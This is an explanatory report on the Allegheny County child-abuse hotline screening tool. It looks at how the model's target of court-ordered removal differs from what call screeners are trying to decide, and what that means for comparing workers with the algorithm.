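# Scoring Workers and AI on a Target the Workers Do Not Pursue

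## Child-abuse hotline screening and the comparison at issue

Call screeners at a child-abuse hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect need an investigation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners have used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. It draws on government records about the family and ranks each report by the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

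Where the model and the screeners disagreed most, the model was the better guide to removal. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, took reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had any such tool, and scored them as a later version of the model would have done. Some of the children whose reports the screeners had closed without an investigation fell into the model's highest risk group, and removal followed within 180 days in 7.1% of those cases. For children whom the screeners had sent for investigation but whom the model put in its lowest group, the figure was 4.1%. (The two evaluators report these rates without setting them against each other.)

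That comparison scores the screeners on forecasting removals, which they were not trying to do. Their training and the law both tell them to judge the immediate risk to the child, as Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026. The same paper makes the charge central to this report, that managers measured workers and AI alike on the developers' "flawed predictive target" and then used the result to justify deploying the tool. Kawakami and her co-authors make this charge briefly, in their discussion, and give no figures for the comparison. They count it as one of six ways workplace AI fails. Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, a summary for the journal's blog, traces such failures to overconfidence in AI combined with too little confidence in workers.

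In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) wrote that before screeners had the tool, they sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here means the risk the model assigned, so the two figures count how often the screeners and the model disagreed. They count screeners' mistakes only if the model's ranking correctly answers the question the screeners had to settle.

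### One referral, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about two siblings who keep coming to school hungry and unwashed. The call becomes a referral, which is a report of suspected abuse or neglect that covers one or more children.

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two kinds. Allegations of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, fall under the state's Child Protective Services (CPS) statute, and the county must investigate every one. Neglect, truancy and parents' substance use fall under the General Protective Services (GPS) statute, and for these, county staff decide whether to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince put the split at about 18% CPS and 82% GPS in the period from October 2019. The AFST informs only the GPS decisions, so any comparison of the model with screeners at this hotline is mostly about neglect and related concerns and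 largely excludes physical and sexual abuse.

The report about the hungry siblings is a GPS referral. The screener checks the details with the teacher and against official data, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up the names in the county's data warehouse. According to a county description quoted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the warehouse links 21 sources, including child protective services, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and county jail bookings. Screeners already had access to such records before the AFST was introduced in 2016, and the county required them to review the relevant ones. But the county complained that nobody could read and make sense of all the records efficiently, and that different screeners reached different decisions.

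The screener also rates the case. In a study of the tool's early use that the county summarizes, screeners gave separate ratings from 1 to 3 for the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child's safety. The screener can run the AFST only after this step, once the referral has complete entries on people, risk, safety and allegations. The score is a number from 1 to 20, shown on a bar that shades from green to red.

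The screener then recommends either screening the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. An intake supervisor makes the final decision. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

For some referrals, the screen shows a default decision instead of a number. If the score is 18 or more and any child on the referral is 16 or younger, the screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" and the software sets the decision to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software sets the decision to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and according to Allegheny County DHS they do so regularly. Under the April 2019 rules, when the low-risk default was narrower, the high-risk default covered 24% of referrals and the low-risk default 4%. For the remaining 72%, screeners saw a score with no instruction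 on how to use it.

After a screen-in, the investigator never sees the score. The county withholds it so that it cannot influence the finding of maltreatment or the decision to remove a child.

### The tool and its versions

Version 1, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance of removal from home within two years, which some papers call placement. The other estimated the chance that a child whose referral the county screened out would be referred again within two years. The screener saw one number, the highest score either model gave any child on the referral.

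*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the developers' report (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), gives an example with two siblings. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15, the highest of the four scores.

Version 2 replaced this at the end of November 2018 and kept only the removal model. The developers gave several reasons for dropping re-referral, including that custody disputes could produce high scores because they led to repeated calls about the same issue. If the siblings' removal scores carried over unchanged, which a retrained model would not guarantee, the screener would now see a 12 instead of a 15. Since October 2019, when the county widened the low-risk rule to its present form, the default for a 12 with both children over seven has been to close the case. The county changed what it was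 predicting and then changed a threshold, while nothing about the family changed.

The inputs changed too. Both versions used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. Version 2 dropped public benefits data, such as food assistance, and added birth records and the allegation, which Version 1 had ignored. The teacher's account of the siblings' hunger therefore could not have affected their score under Version 1, though Vaithianathan and colleagues note that screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation in their decisions.

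To build Version 2, the developers started from 82,211 records of children in referrals between April 2010 and July 2014, each with 451 variables. They modelled only the 45,801 records in which screeners had sent the child for investigation, training on about 70% and testing on the rest. Their method, LASSO, is a form of regression that discards variables that add little to the prediction, and it kept 126. They then divided the resulting ranking into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means that the child is in the top 5% for predicted risk of removal. It does not mean that removal is certain or even likely, and a child with a 20 is not twice as likely to enter foster care as a child with a 10.

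The developers re-estimated the model with new data in July 2019, and the county's 2024 summary labels scores from that date "V3". The tool appears to be still in use, since Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense at the end of October 2026. The page gives no version number, so it is unclear whether screeners still see V3 scores or those of a later model.

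### Goal, target and proxy

The *goal* of a decision, $Y^*$, is what the decision-maker wants to achieve. A call screener's goal is to protect a child who is in danger now. The *target*, $Y$, is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, which for the AFST is removal within two years. No database records whether a child was in danger on the day of a call, so removal serves as a *proxy*, a recorded outcome that stands in for something unrecorded. The *measurement model* is the assumption that links $Y$ to $Y^*$, and people often use one without stating it.

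The county's descriptions of the score name three different quantities. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the prediction as the likelihood of a later foster care placement, which matches the training data. The web page of October 2026 describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Another Allegheny County DHS page with the same title describes it as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. A child can be harmed without any agency hearing about it, and a family can be involved with the agency for years without losing a child. Placement can stand in for harm only if courts, at least roughly, remove the children who are harmed and leave the others at home. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the model, write that a model of this type may be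 predicting how the system responds to a family, so they checked the scores against hospital records of children's injuries.

Even a perfect proxy would leave a second gap, between predicting and deciding. To predict is to estimate what will happen. A screener has to choose between two courses of action, and for that needs to know how things would go under each. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of whether language models grasp this distinction, puts the hotline worker's task as assessing the risk of harm if the worker does *not* intervene. Write $T=1$ for screening a referral in and $T=0$ for screening it out. The screener needs to know what will happen to this child under $T=0$, and whether $T=1$ would improve on it. The AFST's developers trained Version 2 on children who had all received $T=1$. Its score estimates

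$$P(Y=1 \mid X,\ T=1),$$

the probability of removal given the family's records $X$ and given that the county investigates. That is a sensible thing to know. It is the answer to a different question.

Two invented referrals make the difference plain. Neighbours keep finding a toddler alone in the street at night; the family moved to the county last month and has no records there. A fifteen-year-old has stopped going to school, and the family's file goes back ten years. The teenager may well have the higher chance of entering foster care within two years, and a model that ranks the teenager first may be perfectly correct. The screener who sends someone to the toddler first is also correct. (The low-risk default cannot close the toddler's case, since it applies only when every child is seven or older. The county evidently did not want to leave very young children to the score alone.)

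### Accuracy, false positives and AUC

Slides from the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA) webinar *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020) include figures that show how well Version 2 predicts its target. The model flagged about 25% of test referrals as high-risk. Of the flagged referrals, 47.6% ended in a removal, and these made up 53.7% of all referrals that ended in a removal. For 1,000 referrals, these rates work out as follows.

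| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 119 (true positives) | 131 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 103 (false negatives) | 647 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 222 | 778 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a flagged referral in which the outcome occurred, and a false positive is a flagged referral in which it did not. Accuracy is the share of all referrals that the model got right, which is 119 plus 647 out of 1,000, or 76.6%. Accuracy is a poor measure for uncommon outcomes, because a model that never flagged anyone would be useless but would get 778 right, or 77.8%. Never flagging anyone gives higher accuracy whenever fewer than half of the flagged cases turn out positive, because the flags then add more errors than they remove.

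The developers rely instead on the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen referral that ended in removal has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Suppose two referrals ended in removal, with scores of 18 and 9, and three did not, with scores of 14, 6 and 3. The 18 is higher than all three of the other group's scores, and the 9 is higher than the 6 and the 3 but lower than the 14. The removal case therefore has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

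For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 76%, with 74% for Black children and 77% for other children. (Its closeness to the accuracy figure above is a coincidence.) They had reported 77% to 78% for Version 1, but later found those figures too high because some siblings had been split between the training and test data. An AUC of 76% means that the model ranks a removal case above a non-removal case about three times in four. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but far from enough to identify reliably which children will enter foster care.

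All the numbers in this passage use removal within two years as the true outcome. The 131 false positives are referrals with no removal in that time, though some of those children may have been in real trouble on the day of the call. Scored this way, a screener who sends an investigator to the hungry siblings produces a false positive if the family accepts help and the children stay at home. In their evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince instead counted a screen-in as accurate when the investigation led to further action, such as opening a case for services, so they would count this one as accurate.

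## How a decision goal is turned into a predictive target

In 2014, Allegheny County asked for proposals for tools that would make decisions more efficient and consistent, direct public resources to its most vulnerable clients, and improve residents' health, safety and well-being. None of these aims was a variable in a database. By the time the AFST went into use, its developers had two binary variables to train on, removal and re-referral. Allegheny County DHS's methodology report for Version 1 describes how they got from the aims to these variables.

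### From an aim to a label

In mid-2015 the county and the developers chose the hotline as the place to use a model. They decided that a screener would want to know a child's *latent risk*, the chance that the child will come to harm if the county provides no services and takes no action. Nobody records this risk, and the developers wrote that to learn it from data they would need a group of reported children whom the county had then left alone for two years. No such group existed, because the county had investigated about half of the children in its files.

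The developers also had to decide how far ahead the score should predict. According to the report, not everyone agreed on how much screening is about long-term risk and how much it is about the crisis in the call. The developers and the county chose long-term, or "long arc", risk. They borrowed the idea from hospitals, where a readmission score reminds doctors to look beyond today's emergency. Screeners already concentrated on the allegation, so the score would give them something else to consider. This is a sensible way to design an aid, but the developers deliberately chose a target that differed from the screeners' question, which makes it an odd standard for grading the screeners.

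The developers next looked for a recorded outcome to predict. According to the report, findings of substantiated maltreatment have no very meaningful definition for GPS referrals, although they sound closest to the aim. Deaths and near-deaths are objective but too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children were the subject of a call that came more than 50 days before such an event, and the county had screened out 10 of them. The developers therefore used re-referral as the target for children whom the county had screened out, 53% of whom had another referral within two years, and removal as the target for those it had screened in, 13% of whom entered foster care within two years.

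The developers then matched each child's referral to later records, coded each event as 1 if it occurred within two years of the referral and 0 if it did not, and fitted a separate regression for each event.

Oregon DHS faced the same decision but chose a different target, training its screening tool to predict whether a child would be removed from home "and/or involved in a future investigation". The Oregon and Allegheny models could therefore rank the same two families in opposite orders, and each ranking could be accurate for its own target.

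Records can also differ from the judgment of the people who fill them in. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared structured risk ratings with caseworkers' written notes in 2,000 cases from Washington State. The rating was "no risk" 31.5% of the time when the notes described an unsafe home, and 25% of the time when they described medical evidence of sexual abuse. Nobody knows which account was right, so these are not error rates, but a developer who trains a model on the ratings alone never sees the disagreement.

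### The measurement model and the prediction model

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, split this process into two models. The first is the measurement model:

$$\hat{Y}^* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y]$$

- $\hat{Y}^*$ is the developers' working substitute for the goal $Y^*$. Guerdan and her or his co-authors' term for it is the "measurement hypothesis".
- $X$ is the recorded information that the finished model will also have when it is in use, such as a family's earlier referrals.
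- $Z_r$ is information that developers have in their historical data but that the model will not have in use. Race is an example where the law forbids using it.
- $D$ is the decision that people took in the past, here whether to screen in (written $T$ earlier).
- $Y$ is the recorded outcome, or several of them.
- $F_m$ is the rule that combines all these.

The second is the prediction model, which estimates the substitute from whatever is available when a new case arrives:

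$$\hat{Y} = \hat{F}_p[X, D]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $\hat{F}_p$ is the formula the computer learns. $D$ appears only in systems that receive the worker's decision before they predict. The AFST does not, so its prediction model uses $X$ alone.

For Version 2 of the AFST, $F_m$ keeps only the records where the county screened the child in and treats removal within two years as the truth. It uses neither $X$ nor $Z_r$. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that likewise assume $Y^* = Y$. One method in their table has a more elaborate rule, which uses the experts' own decision as the label wherever experts decide consistently and the recorded outcome elsewhere.

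Developers learn $\hat{F}_p$ from data, so they can test it on records they held back. They predict the outcome for each record and compare $\hat{Y}$ with $\hat{Y}^*$. This test does not use the goal $Y^*$, because no record of it exists. For the same reason, nobody can learn $F_m$ from data or check it on held-out cases.

A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Treat danger as a yes-or-no matter. Let $e$ be the share of referrals in which the model's flag disagrees with the recorded outcome, and $m$ the share in which the recorded outcome disagrees with the goal. Then

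$$|e - m| \;\le\; P(\hat{Y} \ne Y^*) \;\le\; e + m.$$

For Version 2's high-risk flag, the APHSA figures give an $e$ of 23.4%. If removal were a wrong indicator of danger in 10% of referrals ($m$ = 10%), the flag would be wrong about danger in between 13.4% and 33.4% of them. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of $e$ but would not help estimate $m$.

Testing on held-out data is still worth doing well. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, found a second mistake in the evaluation of Version 1 besides the split siblings. The developers had picked the model's 71 variables using all the records before setting some aside for testing, so the test cases had already helped to shape the model. When the team rebuilt the model without these mistakes, its AUC fell to 74%.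 This corrected the second equation but did not address whether removal was the right thing to predict.

Comparing AUCs across different targets causes a related confusion. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) describes a model that predicts child abuse and neglect from insurance claims with an AUC of 62.2%, and compares this with the AFST's "considerably higher" 78%. But the AFST predicts foster care, so the gap reflects a different and possibly easier outcome as well as the AFST's richer data. It is not evidence that the AFST is better at finding abused children.

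### Re-referral as a label

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the goal and the recorded outcome used as its proxy. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, so a proxy with a lot of outcome measurement error has low construct validity. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this from *construct reliability*, which is how consistently a measure reflects what it is meant to measure over time.

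A re-referral records only that somebody called again. A father in a custody fight may report the mother four times to gain an advantage in court. A school may report truancy twenty months after a screener closed an unrelated call about a dirty kitchen. Both children get a 1, while a child who is being hurt in a house with no visitors gets a 0 because nobody calls again.

The label was also unreliable over time. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania law began requiring more people to report suspected abuse. Referrals rose, though nothing suggests that children's homes had changed. The re-referral model's AUC was 73% across all years but 68% for referrals from early 2014, whose two-year follow-up ran past the change in the law. The developers saw no similar fall in the removal model's AUC.

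Besides the custody disputes, Vaithianathan and colleagues give three reasons why the county dropped re-referral. First, referral is the most racially disproportionate step, so a model of future referrals over-represents Black children. Second, judging by hospital injury records, the re-referral score seemed to add nothing to the removal score. Third, calls that scored high on re-referral were "resonating less strongly" with screening staff as cases that needed an investigation. Chouldechova and colleagues add that county leaders had never been convinced by the model, and that a county review had found re-referral risk a poor measure of whether a referral merited investigation.

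The county rejected the re-referral model because it measured the wrong thing, not because of its held-out accuracy, which was only a few points below the removal model's. Part of the evidence was the screeners' sense of which calls deserved an investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the later practice of counting screeners' disagreements with the removal score as mistakes. If their judgment was good enough to help discredit one target, their disagreement with the next should be treated as some evidence against it too.

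Re-referral still has some merit as a target. The Medicaid paper cites research in which even unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated cases, fatal injuries and emergency visits. A repeat call is also a natural outcome to check after a screen-out, when the screener has decided the family can be left alone.

### Removal as a label

The developers' case for using removal as the target is stronger. Removal is one of the most severe steps the child protection system can take against a family. A judge has to order it, and the county records every case. Chouldechova and colleagues add that call screeners do not make removal decisions, which reduces the risk that workers will make the score's predictions come true by following it. Some risk remains because screeners decide which families to investigate. The developers also point to hospital records, which show more injuries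 among high-scoring children.

The county's database does not show how well removal tracks danger. Of every 1,000 children the county screened in, about 130 entered foster care within two years. The database would look the same whether those 130 were exactly the children in danger, or 200 were in danger and courts removed 100 of them along with 30 others. The 30 might include teenagers whose parents, after months of fighting but no abuse, refused to have them home. The 100 left at home might include children whose abuser had moved out, so that a court saw no need to act. Saxena and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a caseworker concludes that sexual abuse took place but that the other caregiver has since made the child safe. A child who stays home for this reason is labeled 0 despite the abuse.

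A removal is also a decision, so the label depends on how thoroughly a caseworker investigated, what evidence reached the court, and what threshold a particular judge applied. The Version 1 report likewise explains that a placement shows child protection workers "were concerned enough" to take the child away. On that reading, the model predicts official concern, which may match the actual danger closely or only loosely.

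The gap between removal ($Y$) and danger ($Y^*$) matters most if it varies between groups. In tests on a copy of Version 1, Chouldechova and colleagues found that among children with the top score of 20, courts had removed about 50% of the Black children and 30% of the White children. The model therefore understated Black children's risk of removal relative to White children's, and the team considered adjusting the scores by group. Such an adjustment makes the score a better guide to danger if courts remove children of both races at the same level of danger, but a worse one if courts remove Black children at a lower level, because it then builds that difference into the model. Nobody can tell from held-out data which is true. Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of error feature-dependent, meaning that the gap between $Y$ and $Y^*$ depends on the family's characteristics.

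Better screening could raise or lower the removal rate among screened-in children. If investigations prevent harm, the Version 1 report notes, children who are screened in should have fewer removals than children who are screened out. If many removals are inevitable, good screening should send those children for investigation, and the screened-in group should have more. The actual rates were 13% for screened-in children and 5% for screened-out children. The developers took the second view when they chose their target, but the figures alone cannot show which view is right, because the investigation itself can change the outcome.

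### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment to separate complaints about a model's accuracy from complaints about its target. They ask which worries about the model would remain if an oracle could predict with certainty which children a court will remove.

If the oracle predicts that the toddler alone in the street at night will not be removed, the screener still does not know whether the child is in danger that evening. Chouldechova and colleagues list four concerns that remain even with an oracle. First, removal may be a poor stand-in for severe maltreatment, and a poorer one for some racial groups than for others. Second, the decision may rest on *omitted payoffs*, things that matter to it but that the target leaves out, such as whether a family could use help that the agency offers. Third, the oracle gives no reasons for its predictions. Fourth, it does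 not predict whether stepping in would change anything.

The test takes little effort, and it keeps a discussion about targets from turning into one about AUCs. However, it produces a list of worries without measuring how serious each one is. The AFST's developers applied the test themselves, published the list, and continued to predict removal, which was a defensible choice given their alternatives. Someone choosing between removal and Oregon's combined target would find serious worries about both and no way to rank them.

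The thought experiment can also hide a problem. A screener hears the caller's voice and the details of the call, while the model has only the records. This difference matters a great deal with a real model, but it would be irrelevant to predicting removal if the model were an oracle for removal.

### Checking the score against hospital records

Unlike the oracle test, *outcome cross-validation* produces numbers. Developers train a model on one outcome and then test whether it also predicts other outcomes that experts consider plausible signs of the same underlying thing. Guerdan and colleagues connect this method to two older ideas. A score has *predictive validity* if it correlates with an outcome known to be related to the goal, and *discriminant validity* if it does not correlate with something conceptually distinct.

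The AFST's developers checked the tool's risk scores against records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 to emergency visits and hospital admissions between 2002 and 2015. The rate of injuries from any cause was 14.5 per 100 children in the top 5% of risk and 4.9 in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 for injuries from abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide attempts and self-harm. (One online copy of the abstract gives these figures per 1,000, but per 100 fits the rates in the Version 1 report.) The study used cancer as a placebo, because a score that measures danger at home should not predict it, and found no association.

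This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the habits of courts and caseworkers. The Version 1 report provides similar evidence. Children with a score of 20 had hospital visits for physical assault 17 times as often as children with a score of 1, but for accidental falls only 1.4 times as often. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* describes a similar check in San Diego County, which found no relationship between a model's risk levels and medical encounters unrelated to maltreatment.

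The evidence has some large limits. About 98% of the highest-risk children had no recorded abuse injury, so the tenfold difference is between two low rates. Injuries are also a poor measure of neglect, since a hungry, unwashed child may never be taken to a hospital. The developers' Version 1 analysis used each child's highest score regardless of the order of events, so some injuries could have come before the referral or even prompted it. It also left out about 19% of the hospital records, which lacked a diagnosis code or an admission time.

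Comparing the top 5% with the bottom half also makes the score look better than it is, because it leaves out everyone in between. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared referrals that met the county's high-risk rule with all other referrals and counted medical encounters after the referral. They reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

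| Encounter after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

At the threshold the county acts on, the odds of a later abusive injury were about one and a half times as high, and the association was weaker among Black children for every kind of injury. Surprisingly, among non-Black children the score was associated with cancer slightly more strongly than with abusive injury, and the 95% confidence interval, from 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. The developers say they see no strong correlation between cancer and the score and conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only, but their figures for non-Black children do not support the word "only". The 82,211 records cover 46,507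 children, so a few very sick children with several referrals each could account for the cancer association. Or families with high scores may use this hospital more, in which case the injury ratios are somewhat inflated too.

Outcome cross-validation is weakest when the other outcomes come from the same source as the target. The county's 2024 summary cites a California comparison between a model similar to the AFST and a checklist completed by caseworkers. Of the 7% of children the model ranked highest, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group the checklist ranked highest. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations (33.0% against 12.8%) and more often had three further referrals (29.5% against 12.7%). All three outcomes favour the model, but child protection agencies generate all of them. If those agencies watch some families more closely than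 others, all three will rise for the watched families, regardless of what is happening to the children.

Rival targets can pass the same check. The American Academy of Pediatrics summarized a study of a model that predicts substantiated maltreatment from information available at birth. Half of the children who later went to hospital with maltreatment-related injuries had scores in the top 10%. That is a respectable result for a target other than removal, so the check does not help developers choose between substantiation and removal. To choose, they would have to run both models on the same children, as Allegheny's developers did when they found that re-referral added nothing to removal. They could test the screeners' own ratings of risk and safety the same way. The hospital study compared high-scoring children with low-scoring ones, so it shows that the score contains information about injuries,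 but not whether the screeners' ratings contained more.

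## What hotline workers are trying to decide

In July 2021, researchers mostly from Carnegie Mellon University watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. They wrote two papers from this work. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the staff work with the AFST. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines how the staff's decisions affect racial disparities. The papers agree closely about what screeners want to know when they take a call, but both report on the same thirteen people, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

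The sample of decisions is also small, at 21. The researchers sat with screeners through 32 calls, 7 of which led to a screening recommendation, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Most of the evidence comes from the interviews, which lasted about 47 minutes each.

### Safety and risk

Hotline staff distinguish safety from risk, which outsiders tend to confuse. *Safety* means whether the child is in danger or badly off now, while *risk* means the chance of harm or neglect later. One screener described a dirty home as a risk but not an impending danger.

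Many of the questions screeners ask callers are about safety, such as whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds, whether the caregiver is on drugs, and whether a child molester is in contact with the child. Cheng and colleagues never saw a screener try to predict whether a court would remove the child within two years. They point out that a child with no food at home would starve well before then.

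Screeners can consider more than a child's immediate safety, although Kawakami and colleagues come close to saying that they think only about tonight. In one case from the other paper, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children, some of whom had serious dental problems. A month earlier, someone had reported the family because one child was truant. The AFST score was 11, which the screener considered low, but the screener recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, truancy and dental problems. With only one or two of these, the screener would have closed the case. None of them is clearly an emergency. The screener was adding up risks, some of them slow to develop, and had no interest in whether they would end in foster care.

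### Where the score and the decision come apart

Workers' complaints about the score mix together at least four problems, which affect a comparison between workers and the model in different ways.

The model predicts a different outcome from the one workers care about. One screener told the researchers that most foster care placements do not involve child abuse. For example, a teenager falls out with a parent and tells the police that home is not safe, so the police take custody and the court has to place the teenager somewhere. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether "most" is right. To the extent that it is, a model can predict placements very well without being much use for identifying abuse. A supervisor similarly complained that the tool sometimes gives a high score to a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for missing school.

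The workers' decision and the software's prediction also cover different time spans. In one referral, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and an earlier report had made the same allegation. The software set the low-risk default, which would have closed the case. The screener called the allegation serious and intended to override the default. Both could be right, because a child who misses such medicine can come to harm within days even if no court would remove her in the next two years.

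Workers also have different *information* from the model. In one case that staff described to Kawakami and colleagues, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The county's records did not show the visits, and staff screened the referral in. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because the referral listed the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. The model receives the allegation only as a category from a fixed list, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", and it cannot use what a screener learns about a caller's motives.

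A screener who knows about a dangerous relative should be better at predicting removal, as well as at judging danger, so having extra information does not excuse a poor score on the model's target. If screeners still predict removal worse than the model does, either they weigh their information badly or they are not trying to predict removal. Only the other gaps support the second explanation.

The last gap is between what the score predicts and what workers are trying to decide. In one case, a judge had ordered the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than fifty times. The screener guessed the score would be high, and it was 20, the maximum. The screener still wanted to close the case, because the child was already in custody and investigating the family would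 be no use.

The 20 may have been a perfectly good forecast. It just did not bear on whether an investigation would help. (The screener's reasoning is open to challenge, though. The child would presumably go home one day, and the judge evidently thought that a look at the family was worth having.)

### Omitted payoffs

A little notation shows what the screener's question involves. Let $p_0$ be the chance of serious harm if the county closes the call, and $p_1$ the chance if it investigates. Let $h$ be how bad the harm would be, $s$ the value of any other help the family would get, such as dental care, and $c$ the cost of the investigation to the family and the agency. Investigating is worthwhile if

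$$h\,(p_0 - p_1) + s > c.$$

For the child in custody, the screener judged that $p_0$ and $p_1$ were about equal and that $s$ was small, so any downside was too much.

Suppose an investigation would cut the chance of harm from 30% to 28% in one family and from 10% to 4% in another. If $h$ is 100, $s$ is 0 and $c$ is 3, the investigation is worth 2 in the first family, which is less than $c$, and 6 in the second, which is more. The county should therefore investigate only the second family. Even a perfect forecast of harm would wrongly rank the first family higher, because a child there is three times as likely to come to harm without an investigation.

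Both $s$ and $c$ are omitted payoffs, since they matter to the decision but the target leaves them out. Removal within two years does not measure whether the family could use help with a dentist, or how an investigation affects a family that did not need one. In documentation that Cheng and colleagues quote, the developers concede that investigations can harm families and may also lead them to better services.

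Omitted payoffs are easy to spot in the fieldwork. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor close a referral with a score of 13, reasoning that investigators already had enough to do. Sparing investigators' time is a payoff, and arguably a legitimate one, since an investigator who is busy with this family cannot visit another. Because workload can affect the decision, screening out a referral is not always a judgment that the child is safe.

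### Can the workers' goal be the standard?

Both 2022 papers make the charge that Kawakami and other co-authors repeated in 2025. In the data that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the model was somewhat more accurate than the staff on the outcomes it was built to predict, but they warn that such comparisons may grade workers on "a game that they are not playing". Grading workers on their own goal would solve this only if they share a goal, know what it is, and pursue it without bias, and there are reasons to doubt all three.

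In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at a child-abuse hotline were far more likely to screen referrals in, even after controlling for the algorithm's score. Perhaps with experience workers learn to see danger that newer colleagues miss, or perhaps they become more cautious. Either way, a family's chance of an investigation seems to depend partly on who handles the call, which makes it hard to identify a single standard that all the workers apply.

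Bias is harder to establish. Between January 2015 and July 2016, before screeners had the tool, they and their supervisors screened in 52.5% of Black children and 41.2% of white children in the referrals where they had discretion. The gap could come from their own prejudice, prejudice among callers, or real differences in need, and the rates alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Some staff took the possibility of bias seriously. One screener found the score useful for reports of a dirty house, where it is hard to distinguish danger to the child from a value judgment about housekeeping.

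Workers may be wrong about why they decide as they do, and so may also be wrong about what they are trying to decide. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the screener switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the default.

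Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. Some teams could see a score much like Allegheny's. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. So staff in a different office, talking to each other and not to an interviewer, made the same objections. But Eiermann and colleagues describe these remarks as rationalizations of a disagreement, which makes them good evidence of how caseworkers defend a decision but weaker evidence of how they reached it.

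Workers' inconsistency about danger does not justify using removal as the standard, because they are still not forecasting court orders. But it does mean that their decisions cannot simply replace removal as the right answer.

### Whose goal counts

The county wanted the score to add a longer-term view to the screeners' own, and its case is better than the workers' complaints might suggest. A screener sees one call at a time. Ten calls over six years about missed meals and missed school may each look too minor to act on, even though together they show years of neglect. Screeners who ask only whether the child is safe today will close all ten. The agency is also responsible for what happens to the child over those six years, and employers are entitled to change a job's purpose. Some of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed accepted the longer view in principle.

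Nobody had explained to them how to combine it with their own, or how much immediate safety a given amount of two-year risk should outweigh. Others on the staff thought that long-term risk had no place in screening at all. The removal rates that favoured the model in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation come from decisions made before any screener had seen a score, so the county had not yet presented the longer view, whatever its merits, to the people making the decisions.

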